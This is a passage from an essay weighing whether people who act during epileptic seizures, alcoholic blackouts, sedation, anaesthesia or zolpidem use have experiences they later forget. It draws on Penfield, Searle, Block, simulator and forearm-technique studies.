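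Recordings from patients support the idea. During seizures that impair consciousness, the temporal lobe shows fast seizure activity while the frontal and parietal cortex shows slow waves, about one or two a second, like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* adds evidence from mice that one of the chemical signals that rouse the cortex weakens in such seizures. A rival explanation draws on global workspace theory, which links consciousness to coordinated activity between distant areas of the cortex. On that view, patients lose awareness because the seizure disrupts this coordination.

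If Blumenfeld is right, a patient might fail the clinical test of recall because of the seizure in the hippocampus, and the test of responsiveness because of slow waves elsewhere. Neither failure would show whether the patient was experiencing anything, since the sleepwalkers studied by Cataldi and colleagues described experiences despite large slow waves at the front of the cortex.

Slow waves that also covered the back of the cortex would be better evidence of no experience, as they were in the sleepwalkers. But someone whose cortex was in that state throughout would be unlikely to diagnose pneumonia, so any suppression in Dr Z was probably milder or less widespread. Blumenfeld's hypothesis is therefore a more persuasive reason to doubt experience in patients who do very little than in those whose purposeful behaviour makes people suspect action without experience.

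### Why Bayne thinks many patients have some experience

Many scientists assume that people having these seizures are unconscious. Bayne thinks this assumption depends on a bad test, which credits people with experience only when they can introspect and report it. Few seizure patients would pass, but babies and many animals would fail too. He accepts that we can perhaps expect a healthy, awake adult to know about their own experiences, but somebody in the middle of a seizure is not in that position.

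Bayne prefers to look for intentional action, and argues that doctors already do so with patients who have severe brain damage. Patients in a vegetative state open and move their eyes, but most clinicians regard them as unconscious because they do nothing deliberately. When a patient shows signs of deliberate action, doctors describe the patient as minimally conscious. Bayne also cites a 23-year-old woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state but whose brain activity suggested that she was imagining particular tasks when researchers asked her to. The researchers concluded that she was conscious "beyond any doubt". Bayne thinks that goes too far but finds the result highly suggestive.

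By the same standard, Dr Z and the cyclist probably had some experience, though less than usual. Bayne suggests they were minimally aware of their surroundings or their own bodies.

Their failure to notice what they were doing doesn't necessarily count against this. In everyday speech, doing something unconsciously means doing it without being aware of doing it. Bayne argues that a person could act unconsciously in this sense while conscious perception guides the action. The cyclist might have seen the road and felt the handlebars without ever thinking "I am riding home". This is the unmonitored reading, and it would explain how he could steer without knowing where he was going.

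Experience could also continue in a different form. Many temporal-lobe seizures begin with an aura, such as fear, a snatch of music or a scene. Some definitions limit the aura to the part of the seizure that comes before consciousness is lost and that the patient remembers, which rules out a forgotten aura. Bayne sees no good reason for this restriction. If a burst of electrical activity can produce an experience while memory is working, a similar burst may do so after memory has failed. Some researchers suspect that patients stop responding because a hallucination has captured their attention. Dr Z's first attack, when his attention was fixed on a recollection he couldn't identify, makes this easy to imagine.

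### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can accept that Dr Z acted purposefully and still say that he did so without experience. Research on vision offers some support, because people can guide their movements using visual information they aren't conscious of. Bayne replies that the system guiding these movements is very limited. It can work out how to reach for a cup, but conscious perception first has to pick the cup as the target. He adds that people in psychology experiments who supposedly act on unconscious goals may know what they are trying to do, and be unaware only of what gave them the idea.

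These are good replies to the claim that experiments have already demonstrated complicated action without experience, but they don't show that complicated action needs experience. Conscious perception may select targets in healthy people, while practised habits select them during a seizure. Hughlings Jackson explained automatism in broadly this way, although he also allowed that consciousness might be defective rather than wholly lost.

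The comparison with brain-damaged patients is also weaker than it looks. The woman in the scanner kept following an instruction that a stranger had just given her. Dr Z and the cyclist did things they had done many times, and nobody tested them with an unexpected request. They may have been able to respond to one, but patients often can't during focal seizures. Bayne's standard therefore gives a clear result for a patient who follows new instructions, but a much less certain one for a patient who carries on with an old skill.

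The possibility that the cyclist experienced the road doesn't make it likely that he did, either. The unmonitored reading removes the objection that he would have known what he was doing if he had been conscious. But it needs other support, such as a memory of the road that returned later, and according to the published description, he couldn't remember that period at all.

Ricky's case is harder for the sceptic, because his memory is good evidence that he heard and understood the command. But he did almost nothing purposeful during his seizure, so his case can't show that experience guides the actions of people who do many purposeful things and later forget them.

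## Penfield's pianist, walker and driver, and the dispute over what consciousness is for

The Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described three people with epilepsy who did far more during their seizures than Ricky, the boy who said "yes" but didn't close his eyes. One kept playing the piano, one kept walking home and one kept driving. The philosophers Robert Van Gulick and John Searle later used these patients to argue that consciousness is what makes behaviour flexible. If they are right, flexible behaviour is much stronger evidence of experience than routine behaviour. But their argument assumes that the three patients experienced nothing, and there was little evidence for that.

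### The three patients

The cases come from Penfield's *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975). The pianist was a serious student whose mother could tell that an attack was starting when he paused briefly in his practice. He then continued to play skilfully for a while. The walker sometimes had an attack on his way home from work but kept making his way through busy streets. He might realise what had happened only when he couldn't remember part of the journey. The driver also kept driving during an attack, but he might discover later that he had gone through red lights.

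Penfield called a patient in this state an "automaton". The patient might wander about confused, continue what he had already set out to do, or follow a habitual pattern. He could make few, if any, new kinds of decision. If the situation required one, he might become unreasonable, uncontrollable and even dangerous. Afterwards he remembered nothing of the attack.

Penfield explained this by distinguishing two mechanisms in the brain. The "highest brain-mechanism" plans, makes decisions and directs attention, while the "computer" deals with sensation and movement. He thought these seizures disabled the highest mechanism, while the computer carried on with the last task it had received. This explanation is mostly about the decisions patients could no longer make. It leaves the machinery of sight, hearing and touch working, so it gives no obvious reason to think that the pianist stopped hearing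 the piano.

### How Van Gulick and Searle used the cases

Van Gulick (1989), in *What difference does consciousness make?*, used the patients to illustrate how important conscious experience is for making and controlling plans. Searle discussed them at greater length in 1992. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. During their seizures, the patients could continue routine activities, but their behaviour was no longer flexible or creative.
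2. The patients had lost consciousness.
3. So one function of consciousness is to make behaviour flexible and creative.

Searle asked why all behaviour couldn't be like that of the patients, if people can drive and play the piano without consciousness. He answered that consciousness improves even memorised activities, because a conscious pianist can notice more and adapt better than an unconscious one. He thought this flexibility was one of the evolutionary advantages that consciousness gave our ancestors.

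Both philosophers were talking about experience. Van Gulick wrote that the patients lost "conscious experience in the phenomenal sense", and Searle did not accept that "conscious" has a legitimate sense that leaves experience out. So step 2 must mean there was nothing it was like to be the pianist while he played.

### Block's objection

The best-known criticism of this argument is in Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Block accepts that the patients coped badly with new situations, but thinks neither Searle nor Van Gulick gave any reason to believe that the patients had lost experience, or even had less of it. The walker avoided obstacles, so presumably he saw them. If he found his way home by turning right at a red wall, Block asks, wasn't there something it was like for him to see the red, and wouldn't a green wall have looked different to him?

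The patients had most clearly lost the ability to reason about their situation and decide what to do, which is a loss of access consciousness. Access obviously helps people behave flexibly, because someone who can't use what they see in their reasoning will have trouble adapting to it, but it is not at all obvious that experience helps too. Block thinks Searle confused the two because the everyday word "consciousness" covers both. In Block's view, Searle saw that access was missing, called this a loss of consciousness, and then credited experience with what access does.

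We can learn little from the pianist's behaviour alone about whether he is having experiences. Suppose his mother calls him to supper during an attack and he keeps playing. According to Searle, he hears neither his mother nor the piano. Searle thinks his fingers are following a well-practised sequence, and that he can't stop because stopping would take consciousness. But he may instead hear his mother and the piano as vividly as ever and be unable to use what he hears to decide to stop. Either way, he would keep playing, and if his memory wasn't working, he would remember nothing afterwards.

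Block sometimes makes the patients' experience sound more certain than it is. He says they "show every sign of normal sensation", but the signs are all in their behaviour. The walker's route through the crowd is good evidence that his brain was using visual information, which might be possible without any visual experience. Still, Block doesn't claim to know what the seizures were like for the patients, and his objection doesn't depend on knowing. Searle's argument does depend on the patients having had no experience, so he has to give a reason for thinking they had none.

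One passage in Penfield's book does support Searle's interpretation. It describes a patient who walks through traffic as though he were aware of everything he sees and hears, but who is "aware of nothing and so makes no memory record". Block suggests that Penfield meant "self-aware", which is how he seems to use "aware" elsewhere in the book. That reading is strained, because this sentence is about awareness of sights and sounds. The passage is good evidence of what Penfield believed, but not that he was right, because he had no independent way of finding out what the patient was aware of. He was using a lack of awareness to explain the amnesia, which a failure of memory would explain just as well.

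Even if the patients really had lost all experience, we couldn't work out what experience does just by listing what else went wrong when it disappeared, because a seizure disturbs many things at once. Block illustrates the problem with a story he heard from Tom Bever, in which Martians try to find out what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for by vaporising it. Pipes burst, there is a loud noise and everyone comes out to look, so the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

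Experience could also be a by-product of the processes that make people flexible. Block sketches a model in which information reaches the brain's system for reasoning and control first, and experience comes afterwards. In that case, a seizure that disabled this system might take away both flexibility and experience, as Searle describes, even though experience had never helped the patient to be flexible.

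Block calls the idea that people lose access because they have lost experience a bold hypothesis. He doesn't object to its supporters proposing it as a hypothesis, but he criticizes Searle and others for treating it as something the cases had already shown.

### What Searle could say in reply

Searle had answered an earlier version of Block's distinction in 1990. He denied that there is a separate access sense of "consciousness" and said that differences of degree could account for what the distinction was meant to explain. A person is either conscious or not, but someone who is conscious can be more or less so, from drowsiness to complete alertness. When Searle drives "on automatic pilot", he is still conscious of the road, but only at the edge of his attention. If he were totally unconscious of the road and the traffic, he wrote, "there would be a car crash".

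Block points out that this contradicts what Searle said about Penfield's driver, who was supposed to be totally unconscious and yet kept driving. Searle could try to reconcile the two claims by saying an unconscious driver can carry on for a while but will crash once something unexpected happens. This prediction is sensible and fits with the red lights. But a driver who experienced the road but couldn't use what he saw would probably crash at the same moment, so the prediction doesn't help show that Penfield's driver had no experience.

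Antti Revonsuo, of the University of Turku, suggested a better defence for Searle in a commentary published with Block's article. He argued that behaviour based on experience differs in kind from behaviour that unconscious mechanisms produce, and that experience goes with flexible behaviour that combines information from many sources. If there is good evidence for this in healthy people, Searle doesn't need the epileptic patients to prove it. Searle could then argue from the general pattern that the patients probably had no experience, since their behaviour was inflexible.

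However, one of Revonsuo's own examples casts doubt on that last step. People who act out their dreams during REM sleep often injure themselves badly. Vivid experience drives their behaviour, which may suit the dream but is ill-suited to a bedroom. Since people can adapt this badly to their surroundings while having vivid experiences, the inflexibility of Penfield's patients is weak evidence that they had no experience.

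Searle's conclusion gets more support from blindsight, a condition that can follow damage to the part of the cortex that first receives visual information. Patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when researchers make them guess, some can reliably tell whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They are awake and can answer immediately, so amnesia is much less of a problem than in epilepsy. They also don't seem to use the information unless prompted. In a much-repeated example, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, and several writers have concluded that people need experience to use what they perceive.

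Block makes the same objection here. These patients apparently lack both experience and access, and the lack of access is enough to explain why they don't reach for the glass. The example is also partly imaginary, because their vision in the blind area is probably too crude to pick out a glass.

But Block is impressed that nobody seems to have found a patient with what he calls "superblindsight". Such a patient could say unprompted that there was a horizontal line in the blind area, and use that fact freely, while insisting that they saw nothing there. Their apparent absence suggests that experience and access are closely connected, and Block allows that experience may be part of how information becomes accessible. This is better evidence for Searle's view than anything the pianist did, although patients who lack access would also lack experience if experience were only a by-product of access.

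### What drivers do during seizures

Searle's argument also depends on step 1, the claim that routine behaviour survives a seizure while flexible behaviour does not. Penfield's examples don't fit this very well. His driver failed to stop at a red light, which is one of the most practised habits a driver has. His walker got through crowds, even though a crowd is never arranged the same way twice. Dr Z, who apparently diagnosed a new patient during or just after a seizure, seems to have done something less routine than Penfield's pianist, walker or driver did.

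We also can't tell from three stories how often patients carry on. Penfield had more reason to write about a pianist who played through an attack than about one who stopped. Researchers at Yale have collected more systematic evidence by asking hospital patients to use driving simulators while an EEG recorded their seizures.

Kumar, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated driving in the epilepsy monitoring unit*, studied 51 seizures in 30 patients who drove on a laptop. According to a conference abstract, also called *Simulated driving in the epilepsy monitoring unit*, the patients had explicit instructions to try to keep driving if a seizure began. They drove worse in all 15 seizures that impaired their consciousness, and in none of the 20 that spared it. (The other 16 seizures are not part of this comparison.)

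These results don't by themselves show that even routine driving fails when consciousness does, because "consciousness" here largely means responsiveness, and the researchers used video to help judge both that and the driving. A person who stops reacting to the road is likely to be judged both unresponsive and a bad driver, so the two results were bound to agree to some extent. Driving also got worse in all 13 seizures that affected movement, and someone whose arms are jerking can't steer properly, whatever they are experiencing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Epilepsy and driving*, nevertheless think that reduced consciousness often has a wider effect on driving than problems with sensation or movement.

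A patient whose driving was "worse" might still manage some of the routine, keeping the car on the road for a while and crashing only when something got in the way, much as Penfield's driver kept going but ran red lights. An observer who stopped watching before the crash would think the patient was driving normally.

Whether these abilities survive depends heavily on the kind of seizure. In *Epileptic loss of consciousness investigated by prospective behavioral tests*, patients kept playing video games during auras and during seizures that appeared on the EEG without obvious symptoms. They stopped when a seizure that began in one part of the brain became generalised. The results varied more in absence seizures and in seizures that stayed in one part of the brain.

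Another Yale experiment, reported in *A machine-learning approach for predicting impaired consciousness in absence epilepsy*, tested whether people with generalised epilepsy could respond to something that appeared suddenly while they drove around a track in a realistic simulator. When the EEG showed the start of a spike-wave discharge, a burst of abnormal activity typical of absence epilepsy, the experimenters made a red oval like a stop sign appear on the screen. The driver was supposed to slow down and pull over. If the pedals and the car's speed showed no reaction, the researchers counted the response as impaired. Impairment was more likely when the discharge lasted longer or its waves were larger.

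A driver who missed the sign without changing speed was continuing a routine and failing to respond to something new, as we would expect from step 1. But this was a modest test of flexibility, since the right response was always the same. The researchers also treated pulling over as evidence that the driver had consciously perceived the red oval. It is good evidence of that, but failing to pull over is much weaker evidence that the driver saw nothing. Ricky remembered the command he had failed to obey, so a driver might also have seen the oval and been unable to act on it.

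Drivers' later reports can help with this. Nilsson, Zelenika Zeba and colleagues (2026), in *Focal seizures during simulated driving*, recorded ten people with frequent seizures in a simulator with a car seat, steering wheel and pedals. Each person could drive for up to three hours in total, but the team recorded only three definite seizures and one possible one, in three people. All four events were brief, and none clearly affected the driving.

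In one of the definite seizures, which lasted about 11 seconds, the driver at first drove as before, then pulled over, let go of the wheel and called for attention. The driver later reported obscured vision and a loss of focus, followed by confusion and nausea. The driver had evidently experienced something, noticed that it was wrong and reacted sensibly. The same driver had shown no obvious change during an earlier seizure of similar length. A second driver also pulled over but said only that they were tired, which was how they had ended previous sessions. The third felt a seizure beginning and kept driving.

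These seizures are a poor match for Penfield's cases because they did not clearly impair consciousness. The participants also made frequent mistakes when they weren't having seizures, and only one had ever held a driving licence, so the researchers could easily have missed a slight deterioration. But the results show that somebody can drive through a seizure without any visible change and still have experiences, so continuing to drive is not a sign that experience has stopped.

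Step 1 is probably true of some seizures, but not as a general rule. In the more severe ones, people stop doing even simple things, and in very mild ones they can still decide to pull over. When routine behaviour does outlast flexible behaviour, the patient can often use information that helps with what they are already doing, such as the position of the kerb, but can't use new information to do something different. This is close to what Levy and Bayne say about automatisms. It also makes Block's diagnosis more plausible, because it describes a partial loss of access and leaves open what the patient experienced.

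The simulator tests may underestimate what people can still do during a seizure in everyday life. The pianist was playing an instrument he had practised for years, and the walker was taking his usual route home, whereas the hospital patients were driving a simulated car on a laptop. We would expect a more familiar activity to be less impaired during a seizure.

### If flexibility depends on experience

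If Searle is right about both the patients and the function of consciousness, then the pianist, the walker and the driver behaved purposefully without experience. Their cases would still give us no reason to doubt that a person who deals sensibly with a new problem is having experiences. Routine behaviour would be weak evidence of experience, because people can produce it without any, while flexible behaviour would be strong evidence. Jane Rider pulling an unexpected knife from a latch would therefore be better evidence of experience than Kenneth Parks driving 23 kilometres along a road he knew.

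If Block is right, the patients don't even show that routine behaviour can occur without experience, because they may have seen the streets and heard the piano throughout. Their cases would then give us no reason to treat routine behaviour as weak evidence of experience, although it might be weak for other reasons.

Flexible behaviour could be good evidence of experience even if experience has no function. A running engine makes a noise and warms the bonnet, so the noise is a good sign that the bonnet is warm, even though the noise doesn't heat it. Similarly, the brain processes that allow people to adapt to new facts might also produce experience. We could then infer experience from flexible behaviour without accepting Searle's claim about what consciousness is for.

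To use flexible behaviour in this way, we would need evidence that it goes with experience, and most of that evidence comes from what people tell us. Georges Rey, another commentator on Block's article, argued that if experience might have no effect on anything people do, including what they say, it is hard to see what could count as evidence of it in anyone. Searle's view avoids this difficulty because it holds that experience helps produce behaviour, but that doesn't make the view true. Penfield's patients are also among the worst people to test the view on, because they could not remember afterwards whether they had experienced anything.

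## People who talk and act under sedatives, sleeping pills or alcohol and remember nothing

Nobody questioned Penfield's pianist during an attack, and he could report nothing afterwards. Drinkers and sedated patients can forget just as completely, but many of them can answer questions at the time. If they have experiences that they later forget, amnesia is much weaker evidence that experience was absent than the argument from automatic behaviour requires.

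### Drinkers tested after two minutes, half an hour and a day

During an alcoholic blackout, a drinker is awake, not passed out, but can't remember that time afterwards. *What Happened?* (White, 2003), a research review, describes a survey of 772 undergraduates. Of those who had ever drunk alcohol, 51% had had at least one blackout. Some students later learned that they had driven a car, vandalised something or had sex during a blackout.

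Early research relied on interviews. For *Alcoholic "Blackouts"* (1969), the American psychiatrist Donald Goodwin and his colleagues interviewed 100 hospitalised alcoholics, more than a third of whom said they had never had a blackout. But people can't describe an event they have forgotten, and some may have had blackouts without knowing it. So Goodwin, Othmer, Halikas and colleagues produced blackouts in a laboratory for *Loss of Short Term Memory as a Predictor of the Alcoholic "Blackout"* (1970).

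The experimenters recruited ten men, nine of them through the unemployment office in St Louis. Most met the criteria for alcoholism, and half had a history of frequent blackouts. Each man drank about half a litre of bourbon in roughly four hours. From the first hour onwards, they showed the men children's toys and scenes from erotic films, and asked about these two minutes, 30 minutes and 24 hours later.

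When the experimenters asked after two minutes, most of the men seemed to remember what they had seen. But after half an hour, five of the men remembered neither the toys and films nor being shown any. They still remembered nothing the next day, when they were sober.

We would expect this pattern if the lost-memory reading is right. The men's answers at two minutes show that their amnesia the next day did not indicate what they had been able to see and describe.

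The other five men had also been drinking bourbon and watching films, but they remembered at least part of the session, and nobody would seriously suggest that they had experienced nothing. A sceptic could still argue that the men who forgot had taken in a toy and described it without experiencing it. But the sceptic would need to find some difference between the two groups besides their memories, and the experiment offers no obvious one. Heavy drinkers also told Goodwin's team that they had drunk as much or more on many other occasions and remembered them.

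Another experimenter, Ryback, gave seven hospitalised alcoholics access to alcohol for several days, and five had blackouts. One couldn't remember getting ready to hit another man over the head with a chair. The blackouts lasted from nine hours to three days. It is very hard to believe that someone could spend three days among hospital staff and other patients without experiencing any of it.

### Why the memory never forms

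*Alcohol-Induced Blackout*, a 2009 review, divides memory into encoding (registering something), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (finding it again). People can hold new information in mind for seconds or minutes without storing it permanently. Alcohol interferes with permanent storage by making some of the main cells in the hippocampus less active, according to *Alcohol Induced Brain and Liver Damage*, although the exact mechanism is unknown.

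This explains how a drinker in a blackout can seem normal. He can keep a question in mind long enough to answer it, and he still has the memories he formed before he started drinking, so he knows his friends' names and the way home. But once something distracts him, he forgets the last few minutes. White quotes a researcher whose subjects could talk during a blackout but "could not remember what they said or did 5 minutes earlier".

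When people remember nothing, the brain more likely failed to form the memories than stored them and could not find them. Some drinkers are said to hide money while drunk and find it only when they are drunk again, which would suggest that the memory was stored. But researchers who got people drunk a second time to bring back their lost memories had no success.

Many blackouts are only partial, and in those, reminders often help people recall more. White describes interviews with 50 students who had had blackouts. Four out of five said they eventually recalled bits and pieces. If a student first says the evening is a blank and then remembers a row in a taxi, her later memory contradicts her first report. Some of these memories may be false, since friends who remind somebody of an evening also tell them what happened, but probably not all of them are.

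Alcohol sometimes impairs short-term memory as well as blocking the storage of lasting memories. *Alcohol and Memory* (1971) describes 13 alcoholic men who drank heavily for 12 to 14 days. Their short-term memory got worse as they became more drunk, and blackouts occurred mainly in the men whose short-term memory was impaired. Studies may disagree about this partly because researchers have used "short-term" for anything from five seconds to half an hour. But some very drunk people probably take in less of what is happening, and they may experience less of it too.

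Blackouts are hard to study outside a laboratory. *Binge Drinking and the Young Brain*, a 2018 review, points out that there is no objective test for whether somebody is having one, so researchers have to rely on people's own reports of gaps in their memory. The morning after is a bad time to ask for these reports, because recall may still be impaired. Jackson, Donaldson and Dering (2021), in *The morning after the night before*, tested people who had had at least nine blackouts in a year and found that they did worse on recall tasks within 20 hours of a blackout, even though they were sober by then.

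### Patients who cooperate and forget

Doctors often want a patient to cooperate during an unpleasant procedure, such as an endoscopy, but not remember it. They may give her midazolam, a sedative from the same family as Valium. A moderately sedated patient can still respond to speech, so the doctor can ask her to turn over or say whether something hurts. Afterwards she may have no memory of the procedure and ask when it is going to start.

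*Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children* reports on 35 children who were given midazolam, some of them with ketamine as well. The researchers showed the children pictures and a toy animal, and about an hour and a half later many of the children neither recalled nor recognised them. Although none of the 35 had been deeply sedated, 29 had no memory of the procedure.

Amnesia was also more common among the children who had behaved negatively during the procedure. The groups were too small for a statistical test, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a child who struggled and later says that nothing happened makes it harder to believe that people experience only what they remember. The amnesia itself is slightly less certain because parents confirmed it in only 18 of 34 cases.

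An experiment with remimazolam, a close relative of midazolam, allows a fairer comparison. Researchers showed patients a picture once they had come round from an anaesthetic enough to give their own names. *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam* reports that patients given a different anaesthetic, propofol, remembered the picture, while those given remimazolam did not. Both groups were equally awake by this test, so if the propofol patients saw the picture, the remimazolam patients probably did too. However, giving one's name is a crude test of alertness, and the remimazolam patients may have been drowsier.

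Animal research suggests that a drug can cause amnesia and sedation by separate routes, so its effect on memory need not match its effect on wakefulness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, describes mice bred without a type of receptor that the anaesthetic etomidate acts on in the hippocampus. Etomidate didn't impair these mice's memory as it does in normal mice, but it sedated them just as much.

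### A hand left free during surgery

General anaesthesia is meant to stop the patient from experiencing the operation at all. Surgeons often need the muscles to be slack, so the anaesthetist also gives a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the patient. A paralysed patient who is awake looks the same as one who isn't. In the 1970s the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique to tell them apart.

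1. The patient receives the anaesthetic.
2. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm until it is tight enough to stop blood flowing into the forearm.
3. The anaesthetist injects the muscle relaxant elsewhere. It paralyses the rest of the body but can't reach the hand below the cuff.
4. Somebody asks the patient to squeeze their hand. If the patient does so, the questioner can ask for another response, such as two squeezes for pain.
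5. After the operation, researchers ask what the patient remembers.

The cuff doesn't have to stay tight throughout, because after a while little of the relaxant is left in the blood.

Researchers call a positive response a sign of "connected consciousness", meaning consciousness of the outside world rather than a dream. Two large international studies tested patients soon after a doctor had put a breathing tube into their windpipe, which is a strong stimulus. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017) was the first. *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) was the second, and it included only people aged 18 to 40. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled the results of 22 studies, including the 2017 study.

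| Source | Patients | Responded | Signalled pain | Remembered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and colleagues | 260 | 12 (4.6%) | 5 of the 12 | None of 253 questioned |
| Lennertz and colleagues | 338 | 37 (11%) | About half of the 37 | Nobody recalled the commands; one person recalled the surgery |
| Linassi and colleagues | 1,131 | 393 (34.8%) | Not pooled | 30 of 485 questioned (6.2%) |

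The pooled rate is so much higher partly because many of the older studies used light anaesthesia. Linassi and colleagues also rate the studies' quality as low. The two international studies reflect ordinary practice better, but they tested people at only one stage, so they don't show how many would have responded at some point during the operation.

In one of the pooled studies, 32 patients were given midazolam, a sedative, and alfentanil, a strong painkiller. Twenty-three responded to commands during surgery, and only three remembered anything. The researcher, Ian Russell, suggested that the combination produced "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

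*Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, a 2024 conference poster, describes a later experiment in which 25 healthy volunteers were anaesthetised without surgery and ten responded. The researchers lowered and raised the dose of anaesthetic to find the point at which people respond, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often surgical patients do.

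### What a squeeze is worth

A drugged patient who squeezes a hand on request may have heard the words, understood them and acted on them, or may just be reacting to a loud voice. To distinguish between these, Lennertz and colleagues spoke a nonsense statement as well as the command. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, and four only to the nonsense. This is some evidence of understanding, though it only just reached statistical significance. The other 20 of the 37 responders didn't clearly distinguish between the two.

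Two squeezes for pain are better evidence, because the patient is reporting their own state. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) gives the instruction as "squeeze my hand twice if you are experiencing pain". A confused patient who heard only "squeeze my hand twice" would respond in the same way as one in pain. About half of the responders did not signal pain, so they at least weren't obeying every instruction they half heard. A simple check would be to ask some patients to squeeze twice if they are comfortable.

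Tunstall went further with one woman, keeping her largely awake but paralysed during a caesarean section and communicating with her through her free hand throughout. Few anaesthetists would now consider this ethical. Even if she later forgot the exchange, it would be strange to conclude that she had been an automaton.

Brain recordings can't yet give us grounds to discount these responses as evidence of experience. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) found, in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, that patients could respond deliberately while recordings from the front of the brain showed a pattern that includes slow waves and resembles deep sleep. Commercial monitors that turn the EEG into a single number aren't decisive either. In one experiment, fully awake volunteers took a muscle relaxant without any anaesthetic, and the monitor dropped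 as low as 44, which is within the range recommended for surgery.

### Pandit's intermediate state

The Oxford anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit thinks that patients who respond during surgery are in a state between ordinary consciousness and unconsciousness, which he named "dysanaesthesia". He proposed that people in this state can respond to a command, but pain and the surgery don't disturb them. Live Science's *Strange New State of Consciousness Could Exist, Researcher Says* reported his proposal in 2013. Pandit was impressed by a study of 34 surgical patients, a third of whom moved their fingers when asked.

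His main reason is that they rarely act on their own initiative. If you woke up during an operation with one hand free, you would presumably wave it. These patients lie still until somebody speaks to them, squeeze when asked and then lie still again.

In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, Pandit (2025) reports that lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no muscle relaxant often jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts. Yet in two studies totalling 300 such patients, nobody moved when asked to. People with one free hand do the opposite, even though the level of anaesthetic is similar.

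To explain this, Pandit draws on research on how the brain controls movement. When lower parts of the brain send a signal to the muscles, they also send a copy to the cortex, which compares it with what the body then does. If the muscles can't move, the signal and the result don't match, and this mismatch rouses the cortex. A patient with one free hand would therefore be roused enough to understand a command, and obeying it would reduce the mismatch before the patient woke fully. A patient who can move everything would have no such mismatch, and so wouldn't be roused enough to understand the command.

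Pandit acknowledges that this explanation came after the observations, that it doesn't yet make a testable prediction, and that a single report of an unparalysed patient obeying a command would undermine it. Patients in forearm studies also know beforehand that somebody will ask them to squeeze, which might be enough to explain why they do. Pandit says his classification of movements doesn't depend on whether they are voluntary or "signify consciousness".

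But some of these patients say they are in pain. If five of Sanders and colleagues' 12 responders were truthfully reporting pain, an intermediate state in which surgery doesn't trouble people could describe at most the other seven. Someone in pain may also be too drugged to think of waving for help, so a lack of initiative is better evidence of lost access than of lost experience. Ricky, the boy who remembered a command he had failed to obey during a seizure, shows that a person can hear something without acting on it.

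Russell and his colleague Michael Wang gave a different reply in their debate with Pandit, *Interpretations of responses using the isolated forearm technique in general anaesthesia* (2015). They argued that the types of response are less distinct than Pandit supposes, and that the technique stops patients from responding in more elaborate ways. They also thought it safest to treat any response to a command as a sign that the patient is conscious, because an anaesthetist who explains responses away may leave a patient awake. That rule is sensible in an operating theatre, but because it is designed to avoid missing patients who are awake, it doesn't tell us how many responders are having experiences.

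*Making brain monitoring routine*, published in 2026, says that how to interpret these episodes "in terms of subjective experience" is still under investigation. The patients' amnesia doesn't settle the question. If someone signals pain during surgery and later remembers nothing, the signal is still evidence about his state during the operation, because the later amnesia is only evidence about his memory.

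### Driving, eating and shopping on a sleeping pill

Zolpidem is a sleeping pill, sold in the United States as Ambien. *Fast-Acting Sublingual Zolpidem for Middle-of-the-Night Wakefulness* reports that people have driven, cooked, eaten, shopped and held conversations after taking it, usually with no memory of it afterwards. The drug's American label also lists making phone calls.

*Current evidence and future perspectives in the exploration of sleep-related eating disorder*, a 2024 review, describes several cases of people eating at night while taking the sleeping pill zolpidem. A 45-year-old man began sleepwalking and eating at night after ten days on the drug, and remembered none of the eating. A 71-year-old man opened windows, walked about, left his house and ate. Both men stopped eating at night once they came off zolpidem, and a 46-year-old woman stopped after switching to eszopiclone,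 a similar pill.

By 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received enough reports to require a warning on all sleeping pills, according to *Pharmacotherapy Treatment Options for Insomnia*. In April 2019 it required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for zolpidem, eszopiclone and zaleplon. The agency had found 66 cases over 26 years in which people did such things and came to serious harm. Twenty of them died, from causes that included falls, drowning, car crashes and carbon monoxide poisoning.

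We can't tell much from these figures about how common the behaviour is, because the FDA counted only cases with serious injuries and doctors don't report every case. The cases are also mixed evidence of purpose. Starting a car is organised behaviour, but deaths from cold or drowning suggest that some of these people responded very badly to their surroundings.

It isn't clear whether people who do things after taking zolpidem and don't remember them were sleepwalking or having something like an alcoholic blackout. Zolpidem acts on the same family of receptors as the sedative midazolam and can cause amnesia, so someone who takes a pill, stays up and orders a pair of shoes may have been awake the whole time and failed to store the memory. If they were awake, we would expect them to be able to discuss the shoes while buying them.

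Other cases look more like sleepwalking. *Fatigue in Aviation* suggests that zolpidem and related drugs cause this behaviour more often than older sedatives do because they preserve slow-wave sleep, the stage from which sleepwalking usually arises, and relax the muscles less. This explanation fits well when someone gets up to cook after two hours of sleep. The drug may also both cause a partial awakening and make it harder to remember.

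To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the person had fallen asleep first, and preferably have a brain recording or a record of a conversation from the time. Case reports seldom include this information. The term "sleep driving" implies that the driver was asleep, which makes the matter look more settled than it is. These cases are therefore poor evidence of action without experience, and they also don't provide the kind of evidence about zolpidem that the two-minute test provided about alcohol.

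### How far the comparison extends to sleepwalkers

Blackouts and sedation show that people can experience something and later remember nothing. This weakens the argument that sleepwalkers who remember nothing experienced nothing, but how much depends on how likely a sleepwalker would be to forget an experience.

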